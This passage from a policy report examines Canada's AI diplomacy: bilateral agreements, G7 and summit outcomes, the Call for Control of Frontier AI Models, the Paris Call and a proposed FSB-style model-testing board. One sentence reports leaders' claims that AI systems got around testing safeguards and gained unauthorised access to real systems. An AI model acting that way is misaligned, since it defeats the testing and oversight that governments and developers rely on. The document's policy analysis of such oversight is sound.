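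The memorandum is not legally binding and provides no funding, but it sets deadlines, which the renewed British partnership lacks. Each side was to name the officials in charge within 30 days, and the two were to write a joint workplan within 180 days, around the start of September 2026. They do not have to publish the plan.

The departments also ruled out using the memorandum to share classified information, for which the two countries already have Five Eyes channels.

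The Canadian and South Korean safety institutes signed their own MoU to cooperate on AI safety a few months later (Khan, *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*, 8 July 2026). It is unclear whether they plan to test models together.

Solomon's agreement with Spain is closer to the German one. He signed it in Toronto on 20 May 2026 with Carlos Cuerpo, the Spanish deputy prime minister, during King Felipe VI's visit. The two countries will look for ways to provide access to compute, encourage businesses to adopt AI and connect their industries, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon, His Majesty King Felipe VI of Spain* (2026). They also support "safe and responsible" AI, but the summary contains no plan for testing it.

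| Partner | Date | Who signed | Subject | Money | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU: AI** | 8 December 2025 | Solomon and Virkkunen | Adoption, research, standards and skills | None announced | None announced; separate plan for closer contact between CAISI and the EU AI Office |
| **EU: digital credentials** | 8 December 2025 | Solomon and Virkkunen | Digital ID and trust services | None announced | None announced for AI |
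| **Germany** | 14 February 2026 | Solomon and Wildberger | Compute, research, commercialisation and talent | None announced at signing; up to C$300 million for LawZero in September | None announced; LawZero a possible area of cooperation |
| **Australia** | 5 March 2026 (published) | Senior officials | AI safety | None; each side pays its own costs | Possible joint work on testing tools and methods |
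| **Spain** | 20 May 2026 | Solomon and Cuerpo | Compute, adoption and business links | None announced | None announced |
| **South Korea** | Reported 8 July 2026 | The two safety institutes | AI safety | Unclear | Unclear |

The government described the German declaration as one of "a series of bilateral AI initiatives", so Canada may have signed other agreements with individual countries. In *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Nichols (2026) reported in November that Canada had also joined a wider declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, with France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands.

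### Sovereignty or safety?

Judging by the funding, Canada's AI diplomacy is more about industry and sovereignty than safety. Cohere could receive over five times as much from Canada alone as LawZero could from Canada and Germany together. Solomon also signed the agreements on adoption and compute himself, while officials signed the safety agreement with Australia.

Neither comparison is entirely fair. Canada will own shares in Cohere that it may be able to sell at a profit, and a company that builds large models needs far more capital than a research group. Officials may also be the right people to sign an agreement on testing methods, because their staff will do the work. Without LawZero, though, the safety parts of these agreements would have almost no funding.

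The government's own descriptions have often put sovereignty first. When Solomon visited Berlin in November 2026 for Germany's Digital Summit, his department said his meetings "focused on advancing AI sovereignty". He spoke in a session on building the Sovereign Technology Alliance, joined a discussion hosted by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, and met SAP and the Schwarz group's technology business. He and Wildberger also discussed LawZero and Cohere, and emphasised common standards for AI safety, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026).

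Solomon says the two aims support each other. In Berlin, he said Canada's partnerships would "strengthen AI safety, support innovation, grow our economies". When he announced the LawZero funding, he said it would strengthen Canada's sovereign AI capacity and help ensure that the next generation of AI was "built safely, responsibly, and on Canadian terms". A country with no AI companies or computing power of its own has to accept many of foreign developers' safety decisions, while a country with alternatives can refuse a product it considers unsafe.

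This is a good argument for funding LawZero, which needs a lot of computing power and will now have some in Canada. It is a weaker argument for funding Cohere, because Canadians will probably keep using American models whatever happens to the company.

The investment also creates a conflict of interest. The government expects it to help Cohere build "far more advanced models", which CAISI would have good reason to test. But CAISI is part of the department that Solomon works through, and he has championed the investment. If CAISI's researchers found a serious flaw in one of Cohere's models, publishing the result could reduce the value of the government's shares. An independent tester, or a rule that CAISI must publish its findings on Cohere, would make the conflict easier to manage.

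## What has Canada sought at AI summits and in the G7?

When Canada chaired the G7 in 2025, it focused on getting small businesses to use AI. By September 2026, Carney and Solomon were proposing an international board, which Solomon said would evaluate AI models before their release. In November, Canada signed the Paris Call, which contains some useful promises but does not create such a board.

### The G7 ministers' meeting in Montréal

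Solomon and Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, co-hosted the G7's industry, digital and technology ministers on 8 and 9 December 2025. The G7 is a group of seven large democracies, including Canada, the UK, Germany and the United States. According to ISED, the ministers discussed industrial competitiveness, AI, new technologies such as quantum computing, the digital economy and supply chains. On AI, they focused on what stops small businesses from adopting it.

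The ministers adopted a general declaration, a plan for carrying out the G7's "AI adoption roadmap", and a statement on small and medium-sized firms. The G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) describes steps that businesses, trade associations and governments could take to help such firms use AI.

The G7's (2025) general declaration, issued on the second day, has a similar emphasis. The ministers planned to connect students who have AI skills with businesses that need them. They were also building a catalogue of AI tools that governments could share, so one tax office, for example, could reuse software another had already paid for.

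The ministers' main measure on the most advanced systems was to encourage companies to join an existing framework for voluntarily reporting how they manage risks. They also asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to consider publishing guidance that would make these reports easier to understand. They did not commit to testing frontier models, and the declaration does not contain the word "safety".

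That is partly because the meeting was for industry ministers. They were following up a statement on "AI for Prosperity" that G7 leaders had adopted in June, and could hardly have turned it into a testing programme in two days. But Canada held the presidency, which gave it more say over the agenda than any other member. Solomon's closing statement was about "strengthening digital sovereignty" and accelerating innovation, according to The Quantum Insider's *Canada, G7 Advance Quantum, AI and Digital Infrastructure Cooperation in Montréal Talks* (2025). He was referring to the agreements Canada had made with the EU, the UK and Germany alongside the meeting.

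### The India AI Impact Summit

Two months later, Solomon led Canada's delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023. Critics had been complaining for a year that the series had abandoned its original purpose.

The first summit was about the dangers of advanced AI. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, researchers presented an interim report on the science of AI safety, and more companies set out how they would manage dangerous models. France then renamed its 2025 event the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a paper from the British security think tank RUSI, described discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations that wanted to present work on security threats had to hire rooms in hotels around Paris.

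The Indian organisers wanted AI to reach more people and countries. Some governments have hospitals that can't afford AI tools, or citizens who speak languages that models handle badly. Cheaper computing power may matter more to them than testing whether the newest model can hack a bank. They also have little reason to support safety rules if they expect wealthy countries to write them and keep most of the benefits.

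The critics' concern is still reasonable, because leaders meet for only a few days and a subject dropped from the agenda may not come up again for a year. But the two aims can support each other. For example, the multilingual tests CAISI contributed to could help make models both safer and more useful to people who don't speak English.

The visit was also part of Carney's effort to repair relations with India, which broke down in 2023 after Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, said there were credible allegations linking Indian agents to the killing of a Sikh activist in Canada. AI is a less contentious subject for ministers to discuss than the murder investigation. Solomon met Indian and Australian ministers during the trip, and Canada and Australia published their memorandum on AI safety a few weeks later.

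### The turn towards controls

By the summer of 2026, AI companies were asking for international rules. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a coalition led by the United States. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada supported the idea but that the lunch produced no binding result. G7 leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

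In July, the United Nations brought its 193 member states together in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, 2026). The same month, Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI each published a plan for regulation. All three supported independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about Washington's role (Constantin, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, 2026).

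Canada next worked with other middle powers. In mid-September, Carney said it would make sense to have a global "technology stability" body like the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. On 18 September, Solomon discussed AI safety with other members of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and India as well as the G7 members.

On 21 September, Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, an appeal that the leaders of Norway and Finland organised. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had texted Carney to ask for his support, and Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in", according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, Wall Street Journal, 2026).

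The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They included Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and they asked for three things:

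- **From companies:** safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- **From governments:** common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to expertise and trusted testing for countries in every region.
- **From UN members:** work on a possible international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance, and bring states together when a model's capabilities cross an agreed threshold.

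The leaders asked companies to write mandatory tests into their own protocols but did not promise to pass laws requiring them. This was still a big change for Canada, whose ministers had signed a declaration nine months earlier that relied on voluntary reporting.

The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). US and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Speaking for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, Aguirre (2026, *Statement*) welcomed world leaders' calls for coordination but said the situation needed practical solutions.

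On 22 September, Solomon said he had talked to his G7 counterparts that day about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release, according to the news agency The Canadian Press.

When a reporter asked the next day whether Canada was leading these efforts, Solomon cited domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots. He also said Canada had taken a "very leading" role by investing C$150 million in Bengio's work, according to Karadeglija. That would be half of the maximum that Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. The research investment is serious, but it does not resolve the question about the board.

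### How the Financial Stability Board works

Carney's proposal is modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created the FSB in 2009, after a banking crisis that had spread across borders faster than national regulators could respond. It brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions, and groups that set standards for banking and other parts of finance. It also consults about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups. These details come from the FSB's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), which it released about two weeks before Carney made his comparison.

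FSB members look for weaknesses in the financial system and agree on what to do about them. They then put the recommendations into national rules and review one another's progress. For example, the FSB publishes a list each year of banks so large that the failure of one could damage the world economy. National regulators make those banks hold extra capital to absorb losses.

The FSB cannot pass a law, fine a bank or force a government to follow its advice. It recently proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that use AI, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*. A bank has to follow them only if its own regulator requires it.

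This weakness has not made the FSB useless. Governments joined because they had just seen how much damage another country's banks could do to them. A finance minister who ignores an agreed rule has to explain why to colleagues at the next meeting. A technology board could start the same way, without waiting years for a treaty.

### Would the model work for AI?

Carney and Solomon's proposal is still vague about what the board would do. Solomon described a board that would evaluate models. According to Zeff and colleagues, Carney proposed a body that would help set norms and constraints, while Karadeglija described it as a board to "regulate AI". Each job would need different staff and powers. The Financial Stability Board is a good model for agreeing on norms but a poor one for testing AI, because it leaves the inspection of individual banks to national supervisors.

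AI has no supervisors like those in banking, who can demand a bank's records and punish it for refusing. The UK AI Security Institute has to ask companies for access, and Canada has no equivalent of the EU AI Office's legal powers. An AI board made up mostly of institutes like CAISI would be coordinating bodies that can't demand access to the models it wants to evaluate.

Membership would be another difficulty. The FSB includes American and Chinese authorities, so the countries with the largest banks help write its recommendations. Støre said he had heard the American president say that the only thing that mattered was beating China. The US might join a body that it led, which the heads of the main American labs also wanted in July. Such a body might be the quickest way to get access to unreleased models, but Canada would depend on American decisions about what to test and whom to tell.

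Even willing companies would have reason to limit access, because an unreleased model is a valuable trade secret and each additional government that handles it adds another chance of a leak. It may work best for one or two experienced institutes to do the testing and share their findings with the other members. Canada would gain information it can't get now but would have to trust its partners' tests.

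It is also unclear what would happen after a failed test. Suppose the board found that a new model could help an amateur shut down a power grid. It could warn the company privately, and the company might strengthen the safeguards and submit the model again. If the company refused, the board could tell governments or publish a warning. Only a government with the legal power to do so could stop the release, and only the United States could stop an American company from releasing the model in its home market. Other members could refuse to buy the model or restrict its sale, which might work if they included the EU, Britain and Japan, but Canada alone would have much less influence.

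The members would first need to agree on what counts as failure. The leaders' Call for Control mentions "capability thresholds" but does not set any.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, seven weeks after the Call for Control, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that ten companies signed the resulting declaration, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

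Canada was one of the first six countries to sign the Paris declaration on AI safety and security, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The UK, Japan and Sierra Leone had also signed by the next day, according to the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The list does not include Germany, which had signed the Call for Control.

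| | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments** | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | Nine countries by 10 November |
| **Companies** | None | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and others |
| **Testing** | Companies asked to adopt mandatory tests before release | Developers to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
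| **Incidents** | Governments to share reports of serious incidents | Governments and companies to strengthen reporting and explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| **International body** | UN members to explore creating one | No new testing body; role for the existing network of government institutes |

The wording on testing was probably weakened to get companies to sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. It also has no deadlines, and a developer could argue that an outside test was not "appropriate" for a particular model.

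Some of the other promises are more useful. Developers are to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting a model down even during training or internal use. Testing before release would not be enough if a model caused harm while its developer was still using it privately. Cohere's promise to disclose known risks is also more specific than its October commitment to "keep working with" CAISI.

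The signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them. This would make it much easier to see what CAISI and its partners have tested. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, so an engineer who thought an employer was hiding a dangerous result would have somewhere to report it.

Canada may find it harder to keep the promise of strict compliance with safety standards under the oversight of "competent national authorities". CAISI has no regulatory powers, so the government would have to grant CAISI those powers or find another regulator.

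### The Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants to use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office called the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact". Burnham wants it to cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Of these, the independent checks are closest to Solomon's board.

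The G20 would be a natural place for Canada to pursue the idea. It created the FSB, and Solomon had already raised AI safety with its members in September. Unlike the groups behind the Call for Control and the Paris Call, it includes the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both countries' support to secure global limits on powerful AI. But the G20 normally works by consensus, so either country could block a testing board or insist on a weaker one. Canada and Britain may have to choose between a broad agreement with few obligations and a stricter one among governments that are already willing.
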